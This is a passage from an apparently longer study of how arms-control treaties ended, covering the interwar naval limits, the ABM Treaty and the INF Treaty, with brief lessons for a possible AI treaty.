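| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four categories | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

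Japan got almost exactly the 70 per cent it wanted overall, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides considered essential in a battle. To soften this, the United States agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, the final one until 1938, so Japan would have about 72 per cent of American heavy cruiser tonnage in 1935, when the powers were due to meet again.

Article 21 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty, the escalator clause, let a party exceed its own caps if it decided that new construction by a country outside the caps had materially affected its security. It had to tell the other parties how much it would build above the caps and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same category. Britain had the most reason to watch the obvious outside powers, France and Italy.

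### The revolt in the Japanese navy

*The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces the end of the naval limits to a struggle among Japanese officers that began at the Washington conference. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent of American capital-ship tonnage, the naval officer Kanji Kato was seen in tears, shouting that war with America had started. The treaty also ended officers' careers, and the Japanese naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one.

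Tomosaburo Kato became prime minister in 1922 and wanted to put the naval staff firmly under the navy minister, who might in future be a civilian. He was already ill with cancer and died in 1923. In February of that year he had reluctantly consented to a new defence policy that the army and navy staffs had settled before consulting him. The policy named the United States as the main potential enemy and called a clash with it inevitable, citing American economic policy in China and discrimination against Japanese immigrants.

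The officers who wanted to end the limits already saw a serious American threat in 1923, more than a decade before they succeeded. American naval power had not grown to justify this view. The United States had just agreed to scrap ships and leave its western Pacific bases weak.

By 1930 Kanji Kato was chief of the naval staff, and he campaigned publicly for 70 per cent and against the London compromise. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi replied that refusing the compromise would set off an arms race Japan could not win, much as Tomosaburo Kato had argued. Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the treaty accepted in Tokyo. He was shot six weeks after winning final approval and died of his wounds the following year. Kanji Kato had lost the vote, but over the next few years his faction drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

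### From Manchuria to the walkout

In September 1931 the Japanese army in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, began to seize the region. This broke the Nine-Power Treaty, a companion agreement from the Washington conference in which Japan and eight other states had promised to respect China's territory. *Transition of US-Japan Relations*, by Japan's centre for historical records on Asia (JACAR), describes how the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, connected the two treaties in an open letter in 1932. He warned that Japan's violation could release the United States from the limits on fortifying Guam and the Philippines. Japan had accepted the lower ratio in exchange for those limits.

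The United States then began to build. In the 1920s Congress had authorised eight large cruisers but at first funded only two. After Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933, he ordered almost a quarter of a billion dollars of naval construction, and a year later Congress approved more than a hundred ships over eight years. The plan was to bring the fleet up to the treaty limits. While the Americans had built less than their quota, Japan's fleet had been stronger relative to theirs than the agreed ratios provided for. Japan now stood to lose that advantage even if the United States kept to the treaties.

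In 1934 Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same ceiling for all three navies. On 29 December, two days before the deadline, it gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty in 1936. In the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State, December 29, 1934* (1934), Cordell Hull expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

The powers met again in London in December 1935. Britain and the United States refused Japan equality, and Japan withdrew on 15 January 1936. Its spokesman, quoted in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Japan Withdraws* (1936), denied that Japan wanted a naval race but said that American construction up to the treaty limits was causing unease. Few people in Washington or London seemed alarmed, since leaders in both expected to win any race that followed. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day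 after the limits expired.

### Whether a changed threat ended the treaty

The United States was building more ships by 1934, but Japan had helped to create the danger that its admirals described. The American build-up came after Japan invaded Manchuria, and Stimson's warning was a response to the invasion. The build-up is also a poor explanation for Japan's exit from the treaty, because Japan's basic calculation had not changed. The United States could still outbuild Japan, and leaving the treaty removed the American limits as well as the Japanese ones.

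In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, Fatton (2017) argues that the Japanese navy behaved rationally as an institution. Its duty was to oppose limits that endangered national security, and he thinks the naval limits did so by the mid-1930s. He blames the government, which should have put diplomacy first but could not resist the navy. He traces the navy's excessive influence to flaws in civil-military relations dating from the early Meiji era, in the late nineteenth century. In a book on the same subject, he adds that the navy persuaded policymakers to see the United States as inherently hostile.

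Asada explains how opponents of the treaty took over the navy, and Fatton explains why the navy could then impose its view on the government. Neither account fully explains the timing. The constitutional flaws Fatton describes already existed in 1922 and 1930, yet the government overruled its naval staff in both years. The factional struggle Asada describes fits the dates better, but its outcome depended partly on events outside the navy, including the attack on Hamaguchi and the conquest of Manchuria.

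The naval limits were part of a wider settlement in which Japan could feel safe with a smaller fleet as long as it did not try to take over territory in China that the United States wanted to keep open. Once Japan chose expansion, war with the United States became more likely, and Kanji Kato's case for a larger fleet became harder to answer. The economic case for limits also weakened. Governments saw naval spending as a waste in the 1920s, but by the mid-1930s it seemed to be reviving Japan's economy.

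Threat perception was therefore necessary for the treaty's collapse, but it was not new. The larger change was that the officers who had held this view since the early 1920s gained control of policy, while their country's actions were making their predictions come true.

### What the end date did

The dates written into the treaties largely determined when the crisis came. A party that wanted to leave the Washington treaty at the first opportunity had to give notice by the end of 1934. The London treaty required a conference in 1935 and would lapse at the end of 1936 whether or not anyone gave notice. Every government therefore had to take a public position on the ratios after Japan's supporters of naval limits had lost most of their influence.

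The same dates may have kept the Washington treaty in force through the earlier dispute over Manchuria. Japan announced its departure from the League of Nations in March 1933, but it could not lawfully leave the naval treaty before the end of 1936. If the treaty had allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, it could easily have ended then. A later end date, or none, might have given Japan's moderates time to recover, though by 1934 there was little sign of a recovery. It might equally have led the navy to build in secret.

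### Escalator clauses in practice

In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France tried to preserve some limits by signing a second London treaty, whose text is in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The treaty abandoned limits on the total size of navies and mainly restricted individual ships. Battleships still could not exceed 35,000 tons, and their guns could not exceed 14 inches. If any of the Washington powers had not accepted the smaller guns by April 1937, the limit would return to 16 inches. Each party also had to announce its building plans every year and give the details of each ship at least four months before starting it.

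The new escalator clause applied if a country outside the treaty built or authorised ships above the limits. A party that wanted to respond had to notify the others, and the parties then had three months to try to agree on the smallest possible increase.

With the treaty about to expire, governments were already using the older clause from 1930 as an orderly way to avoid scrapping old ships. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reported that Britain announced it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its quota, and that the United States did the same "very reluctantly". Japan then kept 15,000 tons of old submarines. These increases were more than a quarter of the relevant caps. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that the United States had itself suggested that Japan use the clause.

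The 14-inch limit failed next. Britain pressed Japan to accept it, but Japan refused, and the limit went back to 16 inches. According to a 1937 telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Britain feared that Japanese building would lead others to invoke the escalator clause and bring down the whole treaty system.

In early 1938 the three treaty powers heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships and asked whether this was true, but Japan would not tell them. Japanese naval circles, in a report preserved by Papers Past, defended secrecy as essential for a weaker navy. This was the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it kept the treaty powers from learning whether they needed to respond.

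In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), the U.S. State Department admitted that there was no completely convincing evidence against Japan, but Washington still wanted freedom to build battleships of any size. The department drafted a note saying that Japan's silence left the treaty powers no choice but to accept the reports. The United States and Britain invoked the clause that spring. France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that figure.

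In June 1938 the parties settled on a new maximum of 45,000 tons. The British government told parliament that this was higher than it had wanted but the lowest figure on which they could agree, and promised to build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard, 1938). The rumours had understated the problem. In November 1937 Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

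The United States had wanted no upper limit at all, but the consultation required by the escalator clause produced one. The three parties could respond to Japan while keeping their agreement and their exchange of information, and without having to guess how far the others would go. But the maximum rose by 29 per cent, and it never applied to Japan, which had caused the increase. War broke out in Europe fifteen months later, so the new limit was barely tested. An escalator clause in an AI treaty would face the same difficulty if a state outside the treaty could hide its most powerful systems.

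### What fourteen years of limits achieved

Between signing the Washington treaty and the end of 1936, the United States, Britain and Japan started only two battleships, both British and permitted by the treaty. In 1921 they had been planning or building dozens. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, historians generally agree that the system reduced defence spending and improved relations for a time, although it did not stop naval officers from competing. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, credits the system with the unexpected benefit that Britain gave up its naval supremacy to the United States with very little friction, because both could call the result parity.

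*The Washington Conference, 1921-22* argues that these gains came with a serious drawback, because the limits slowed British and American rearmament in the 1930s. This argument is more convincing for battleships, which neither country could start building between 1931 and the end of 1936, than for the rest of the fleet. The United States spent years below its treaty limits because Congress and successive presidents did not want to pay for more ships.

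Hall concludes that the system was vulnerable because it left out some important naval powers and types of ship. Germany was outside it until Britain made a separate agreement in 1935, and cruisers were left out until 1930. But covering more types of ship was also risky. In the 1920s Japan could accept fewer battleships partly because it was free to build cruisers and submarines. The 1930 treaty ended that freedom, and Kanji Kato's faction used the fight over the treaty to take over the navy.

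## The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, its president cited threats from countries and groups that the treaty did not bind. At the time, he was calling the leader of Russia, the main other party, his friend. Japan, by contrast, had left the naval treaties because its navy regarded the United States as its likely enemy.

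### Why two rivals limited their defences

The treaty rested on the idea that a country can make nuclear war more likely by defending its people against nuclear missiles. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other because each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. A good enough defence might let one side strike first and then stop the other's remaining missiles. The other side would probably respond to such a defence by building more missiles.

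In a hypothetical example, a state has 1,000 missiles, expects 200 of them to survive a surprise attack, and thinks 200 are enough to deter one. Its rival then builds interceptors that can stop 150. To get 200 through, the state now needs 350 survivors, which means 1,750 missiles at the same survival rate. The 150 interceptors therefore give it a reason to build 750 more missiles, and a limit on interceptors removes that reason. Defending missile silos, by contrast, reduces the number of missiles a state needs, because more of them survive an attack.

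In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, asked the Soviet premier to agree to strict limits on missile defences, and he refused. That September, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, McNamara announced a thin nationwide defence against an accidental Soviet launch or a small Chinese attack. American planners were already worried about a third country before the treaty existed. In 1969 Richard Nixon redirected the programme towards protecting missile silos, and talks with the Soviet Union began that November.

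### One site and a hundred interceptors

The ABM Treaty (1972) banned any defence of a country's whole territory and even "a base for such a defense". It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow. The United States finished one in North Dakota and shut it in 1976 because it was expensive to run and could do little. For most of the time the treaty was in force, the United States had no defence against long-range missiles, so the treaty deprived it of very little that it could have built.

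Article V banned developing, testing or deploying anti-ballistic missile systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Article VI required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country, facing outwards. Large radars take years to build, so if one side started building a forbidden one, the other would have early notice of a nationwide defence. Each country used its own satellites to check the other's compliance.

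A Standing Consultative Commission dealt with doubts about compliance and could also discuss "possible changes in the strategic situation". It could not impose penalties (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice under a supreme-interests clause. It had no escalator clause, despite the earlier American concern about China.

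The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. Its effect on offensive weapons was disappointing. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* notes that both countries went on adding warheads, because a companion agreement froze only the number of missiles and each new missile could carry several warheads. They might have added more if they had faced large defences, but that is impossible to check.

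### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 the United States detected a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 800 kilometres from the nearest border. Its location clearly broke the rule on early-warning radars. Twenty senators later told Ronald Reagan that building it inland reduced warning time by at least six minutes, and they took this as a sign that the radar was really meant to direct interceptors.

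*The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a secret CIA report of June 1986, which had already concluded that the radar would fill a gap in the Soviet early-warning network. The Soviet Union had put it in the wrong place to save money and keep it near transport. The radar did violate the treaty, but it was less dangerous than the senators feared.

American officials raised the radar in the consultative commission in autumn 1983, and the dispute lasted another six years. In December 1986 a Communist Party official, Vitaly Katayev, admitted in an internal memo that the radar violated the treaty. The following September a Soviet physicist took members of Congress and journalists to the site, and they took more than a thousand photographs. Mikhail Gorbachev then offered to halt construction for a year. George Shultz, the secretary of state, replied that the United States would accept only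 dismantlement, and Soviet ministers kept looking for something in return.

Washington could have declared a "material breach", which would have given it a legal right to suspend the treaty. Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, sent the president a paper on this option in July 1988, published as *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. Most officials thought the radar qualified as a material breach. But no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and opponents warned that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak. The United States instead refused to conclude the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut long-range nuclear forces, until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar.

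That worked, but only because the Soviet leadership wanted START and was willing to admit a mistake. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to remove the radar without conditions. A month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar, a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had openly violated the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Workers began taking it down in 1990.

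### The broad interpretation of 1985

The American challenge to the treaty came from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's 1983 research programme for defences, some of them in space, against a massive missile attack. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test space-based defences that used new physical principles, such as lasers. His announcement surprised Secretary of State George Shultz and alarmed NATO allies.

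The legal dispute was over the meaning of "ABM system". Article II defines it as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, treated that list as part of the definition. On this reading, a laser in orbit would fall outside Article V and be covered only by a statement attached to the treaty, which restricted deployment but did not mention testing. Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, replies that the word "currently" would be pointless if the list were exhaustive. She adds that the attached statement uses "ABM systems" for technologies that did not yet exist.

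Supporters of the broad reading also relied on the negotiating record. In a secret directive, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985), Reagan wrote that Soviet negotiators had resisted American attempts to restrict future technology. If so, the United States had been obeying a rule that the other side never accepted. In *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, De Tar (1988) also draws on formerly classified parts of the record, but concludes instead that both countries intended to ban testing. Harbour and De Tar make the stronger case about the text. The supporters' argument from the record is harder to dismiss, but it awkwardly implies that the Senate approved a different treaty from the one American negotiators had made.

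Reagan retreated within a week, issuing a directive that called the broad interpretation "fully justified" but kept SDI within the stricter one, even though this made the program somewhat slower and more expensive. The program could work within those limits because its research was at an early stage. Congress then made it hard for Reagan to reverse his decision by refusing to fund tests that broke the strict reading. In 1988 the Senate attached a condition to the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that barred later presidents from reinterpreting it in ways that contradicted what officials had told senators. Bill Clinton's administration formally returned to the strict reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in July 1993.

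Japanese cabinets had much more success with reinterpretation than Reagan did, partly because they normally controlled a parliamentary majority, while he needed money from a Congress that disagreed with him.

### The failed attempts at amendment

Even before the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, President George H. W. Bush had redirected SDI towards stopping smaller attacks "whatever their source". The new plan included about 1,000 interceptors in space, which the treaty banned under either reading. In September 1992 his government asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow six sites with 150 interceptors each, a total of nine times the existing limit. The amendment would also have let each country deploy defences in space after ten years.

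Clinton withdrew the proposal, and his administration's *Presidential Decisions on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Theater Ballistic Missile Defenses* gave priority to theatre defences, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. The treaty allowed these but did not define the line between them and strategic defences. American and Russian negotiators spent four years trying to settle it. In September 1997 they agreed to permit interceptors with speeds up to 3 kilometres per second, provided that neither country tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Other agreements covered faster interceptors and named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors.

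Clinton never sent these agreements to the Senate, where they needed a two-thirds majority. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run on the ABM*, a 1994 law required that majority for any substantive change to the treaty. Heritage, a conservative think tank, also argued in *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved. Many Republicans did not want to restore it.

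In 1995 American intelligence agencies predicted that no new country would be able to hit the mainland United States with a missile for at least fifteen years. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, concluded that North Korea or Iran could do so within about five years of deciding to, perhaps with little warning. Six weeks later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The third stage failed, but few in Washington had expected the rocket to have one.

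Clinton asked Russia in January 1999 to amend the treaty so that the United States could deploy a limited national missile defence. Russia refused. In September 2000, after a failed interception test, Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

### The American notice

George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and made Rumsfeld his defence secretary. On 1 May he said that the United States must "move beyond the constraints" of the treaty. Talks with Russia continued into November but produced no amendment. Vladimir Putin also rejected an American proposal to withdraw together.

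The attacks of 11 September 2001 weakened the opposition at home. Senate Democrats had been preparing to require congressional approval for tests that would breach the treaty, the same kind of restriction Congress had used against Reagan. After the attacks, they dropped the idea in the name of national unity.

On 13 December the United States gave notice of withdrawal to Russia and the three other successor states. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001) argued that states and other groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had shown they would use them against Americans, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. It said that these events "pose a direct threat to the territory and security of the United ...". In his *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), Bush said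 that the greatest threats to the United States and Russia no longer came from each other, but from terrorists and "rogue states".

No one could overrule President George W. Bush's decision in 2001 to withdraw from the treaty. Earlier that year, the American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* (2001) had observed that the treaty provided no way to review such a decision. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

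### A new threat or an old ambition

There is good evidence that people in Bush's party wanted missile defence whatever North Korea did. In 1994, four years before North Korea's launch over Japan, 350 Republican candidates for Congress pledged to deploy it. Four months before the September 11 attacks, Bush announced that he intended to move beyond the treaty. North Korea had not flown another long-range missile since 1998, and the September 11 attackers used airliners, which missile interceptors would not have stopped.

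Clinton's change of position is the best evidence on the other side. In 1993 he restored the strict reading of the treaty and withdrew his predecessor's proposed amendments, but by 1999 he was seeking an amendment himself. That July he signed a law making national missile defence official policy. The Senate had passed its version by 97 votes to 3. Domestic pressure contributed, but Republican enthusiasm alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such a lopsided vote.

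The new threat therefore seems to explain why a limited defence won support from both parties. The older ambition better explains why Bush was willing to leave the treaty when Russia refused to change it, while Clinton postponed the decision. Bush also wanted freedom to test at sea and in space, so the modest amendment Clinton had sought would probably not have satisfied him. Still, any president determined to deploy a defence might eventually have had to leave the treaty.

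### What followed

Russia's first reaction was mild. In a statement circulated at the United Nations with Lavrov's *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation* (2001), Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to overcome missile defences. In May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty to cut each country's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Supporters of withdrawal could fairly say that the arms race critics had predicted had not begun.

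The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it would no longer abide by START II, a 1993 agreement to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Russia's ratification law of April 2000, quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), had already listed an American exit from the ABM Treaty among the events that would justify leaving START II. This was a real loss, but its size is uncertain because START II had never entered into force. Russia stayed in the original START treaty, although the Soviet Union had warned in 1991 that START depended on American compliance with the ABM Treaty.

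In March 2018 Putin presented new delivery systems, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Many American officials doubt this, since work on the glide vehicle goes back to Soviet efforts to defeat SDI, and Russia had other reasons to modernise. Both accounts may be partly right. Russia has spent heavily on weapons whose main advantage is that they can avoid missile defences, and the treaty would have made those defences easier to predict.

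The United States meanwhile built far less than Russia had feared. By the end of 2017 it had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. This was fewer than half the 100 the treaty had allowed, though the treaty had prohibited their locations and purpose. Operators would fire several interceptors at each incoming warhead, so the system might intercept about a dozen of Russia's roughly 1,500 deployed strategic warheads.

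Russian planners also had to consider what the United States might build later. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered work on what became Golden Dome, a defence of the whole country that would include interceptors in space. His order covered attacks by "peer" adversaries, meaning Russia and China, as well as by rogue states. That May he said the system would cost $175 billion and promised it would be working before his term ended in January 2029. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the same month that space-based interceptors able to stop just one or two North Korean missiles would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over twenty years.

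Russia and China have jointly condemned the plan as deeply destabilising. Its supporters answer that both countries were expanding or modernising their arsenals anyway. Bush promised in 2001 that withdrawal would not undermine Russian security, and he may well have meant it, but he left no limit on a later president with larger aims. Egel and Vaynman note that the United States has since worked hard to keep missile defence out of arms control negotiations.

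### A limit for two countries and a threat from a third

The worked game from the theory chapter helps explain why the treaty survived Krasnoyarsk and then ended when relations were good. For a state that fully trusts its rival, mutual restraint at 3 a year is worth 15 today, and arming is worth 8. If an outside power cuts the value of mutual restraint to 2 a year, restraint is worth 10, and the state still stays. If the state also stops fearing its old rival's response, each year without the limit is worth 2 instead of 1. Arming is then worth 12 (4 now and 8 from later years), and the state leaves. If only its fear of the rival had faded, it would have stayed, because restraint would still have been worth 15.

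In the 1990s, North Korea made missile defence seem more useful to the United States, and Russia's weakness made its likely response seem tolerable. Better verification would not have saved the treaty, because American officials were not accusing Russia of cheating.

An escalator clause might have helped by letting each party add interceptors in proportion to the number of long-range missiles that other states had tested or deployed. Russia would have had a ceiling to plan against, and the United States would have had a legal way to respond to North Korea. The two countries would still have had to agree on how to count a missile that had flown only once and failed. Russia would also have worried about the radars, because a network that can track a few North Korean warheads across the Pacific can support many more interceptors later. That is why the 1972 negotiators banned a "base" for a national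 defence.

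## The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

Washington and Moscow each came to dislike the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty because other countries were building missiles, much the same reason the United States gave for leaving the ABM Treaty. With the INF Treaty, one party also accused the other of secretly building the banned weapon. The treaty ended in August 2019, after 31 years in force.

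### What the treaty banned

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit most NATO countries but not the United States. Some European leaders doubted that Washington would risk its own cities to defend theirs. In December 1979 NATO agreed to station 572 American missiles in five European countries and to seek talks on limiting both sides' missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that few people expected the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20s altogether. In 1981 Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if it did. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983, returned in 1985 and accepted the idea in 1987.

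The treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads. It also banned producing or flight-testing new ones. It had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were at risk. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692. According to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, this was the first agreement to reduce nuclear arms instead of setting a ceiling on them.

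Inspectors could visit declared bases and storage sites at short notice. Each country could make 20 visits a year at first and 10 a year by the end, for a total of 185 over 13 years. Inspectors also continuously monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country. These inspection rights expired in May 2001, although the ban was permanent.

### Why zero is easier to check than a ceiling

Suppose a satellite has a 5 per cent chance of spotting any given mobile missile in a month. If a country has secretly built 20 banned missiles, the chance of spotting at least one is 64 per cent, and one is enough to prove a violation. Now suppose a treaty allows 100 missiles and the country has 120. The satellite will spot about six a month, and all six could be legal. To prove a violation, the other side would have to count more than 100 at once.

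At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe but wanted to keep 33 SS-20s in Asia. Inspectors would then have had to check that there were only 33 and that none had moved west.

A ban loses some of this advantage when the forbidden weapon resembles a legal one. A cruise missile's range depends partly on how much fuel it carries, which a satellite cannot see. The Soviet Union had wanted to count American aircraft and sea-launched missiles around Europe, but the treaty followed the American proposal and covered only missiles on land, so both countries could keep cruise missiles of any range on ships and aircraft. The same cruise missile could therefore be legal on a ship and illegal on a truck. These terms suited the United States, which had the stronger navy, and spared both countries from inspecting warships. Either country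 could also test a naval missile from land, as long as it used a fixed launcher built only for tests.

The United States and the Soviet Union could still use other weapons to reach the targets that the banned missiles had covered. Frank Carlucci, the American defence secretary, told senators in 1988 that the Soviet Union could aim its long-range missiles at Europe instead. In October 2015 Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles more than 1,500 kilometres at targets in Syria, and the treaty did not forbid it.

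### Russia's complaints about its neighbours

In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, a senior Russian official, told the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty and deploy missiles "to counter Iran, Pakistan, and China". That year Russia proposed at the United Nations that other countries join the ban. The United States supported the proposal, but no other country joined. In 2014 a Russian deputy defence minister said that almost 30 countries had missiles of the kind the treaty banned, most of them close to Russia.

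Russian leaders also complained about NATO. After leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States planned to put interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. In 2007, Vladimir Putin threatened to leave the INF Treaty so that Russia could deploy missiles able to hit those sites.

Russia could have cited either concern and lawfully left the treaty on six months' notice. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Russia may have stayed to delay an American response while it finished developing new missiles.

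### The evidence on the 9M729

American officials first noticed tests of a new Russian cruise missile in 2008. They told Congress of their concerns in 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. Two senators asked whether Barack Obama's administration had kept quiet to protect the New START treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, said the government had not known at first that the missile was meant for use on land.

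Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public explanation in November 2018. He said that Russia had probably begun developing the missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. Russia first flew it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. The treaty covered this case by treating all missiles of one type alike, but the United States first had to establish that both tests involved the same missile.

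Russia acknowledged the 9M729 only after Washington published its name in late 2017. Russia then said the missile was an improved version of a legal one and had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range. In January 2019 it showed the missile's canister to reporters and foreign military attachés, and said the extra length held a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away, arguing that no one can tell how far a missile can fly by looking at its canister.

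The United States has not published its flight data, so outsiders cannot check the finding directly. The best indirect evidence is that US allies came to agree with it. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment", but in December the alliance's foreign ministers endorsed the finding without that qualification. Germany's minister agreed, even though his government wanted to keep the treaty and so had reason to look for an innocent explanation. Russia's public case depends on a closed canister and its own description of one test.

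### The American launchers in Romania

Russia accused the United States of three violations in return. Two of the charges are weak. Russia said that the target missiles in American missile defence tests had banned ranges, but the treaty expressly allowed old rocket stages to be used for research. It also said that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, although a drone, unlike a cruise missile, releases its weapons and returns to base.

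The third charge concerned a missile defence site in Romania that began operating in May 2016. The site uses a version of the Mk-41, the launcher from which the American navy fires both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that this version lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk. The United States also had the better legal argument, because the treaty's definition covered launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles, and it had never tested the Mk-41 with one. But the treaty did not require the land and sea versions to look different, so Russia had to take the American account of the software on trust.

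### How the United States left

Obama's administration stayed in the treaty and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. Donald Trump's administration did the same at first. In December 2017 a senior official called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability", although the Pentagon also began treaty-compliant research on an American missile.

Trump reversed course in October 2018, citing both Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had told Congress in 2017 that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. John Bolton, who became Trump's national security adviser in April 2018, had argued in 2014 that the treaty restricted American options in East Asia but did not bind China.

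In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply with the treaty. In Geneva in January, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to show that the 9M729 could not reach the banned range if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its obligations, citing Russia's breach, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, so neither country treated the limits as binding during the notice period. The treaty ended on 2 August.

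### The violation, China and the missing inspectors

Russia's violation gave the United States legal grounds for suspension and helped Washington win over its allies, but the violation does not explain the timing. American officials had raised it with Russia five years before Trump's announcement. Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, thought the missile gave Russia no significant military advantage, though he feared that tolerating it would undermine other agreements.

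China's missiles were not new in 2018 either. The clearest change that year was that Bolton, who already wanted to leave the treaty because of China, began advising the president. Japan also left the naval treaties after a change in who controlled policy, rather than after discovering a new threat. Still, both of Trump's stated reasons probably mattered. European allies would have had much more reason to oppose withdrawal without Russia's violation. NATO said in 2019 that it did not intend to put new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, so the United States would have had less use for the missiles it was now free to build if it had not been concerned about China.

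Russia's worries about its neighbours are a less convincing explanation for the 9M729. If Coats's dates are right, Russia probably began work on the missile before asking other countries to join the ban, so their refusal did not prompt the work. General Paul Selva, the second-ranking American military officer, also told Congress in 2017 that Russia had deployed the missile to threaten NATO facilities.

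The inspections that ended in 2001 would probably have missed Russia's new cruise missile, the 9M729, because inspectors could visit only declared sites and the Russian plant they monitored assembled ballistic missiles. American intelligence detected the missile's tests without them. The greater problem was that the two countries had stopped using their joint commission to settle disputes. It did not meet between 2000 and November 2016, about a month before Russia deployed the missile. A right to examine a suspect missile's engine and fuel tank might have helped more than another decade of visits to old bases. Although an American negotiator said in January 2019 that an inspection could not confirm the 9M729's range, the size of its fuel tank would have narrowed the estimate.

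### Whether repair or extension was possible

The Soviet Union dismantled its illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk partly because it wanted a new treaty that the United States was withholding. In 2019 the United States demanded that Russia destroy a missile already in service, and offered little in return except to stay in a treaty that Russian officials had long disliked.

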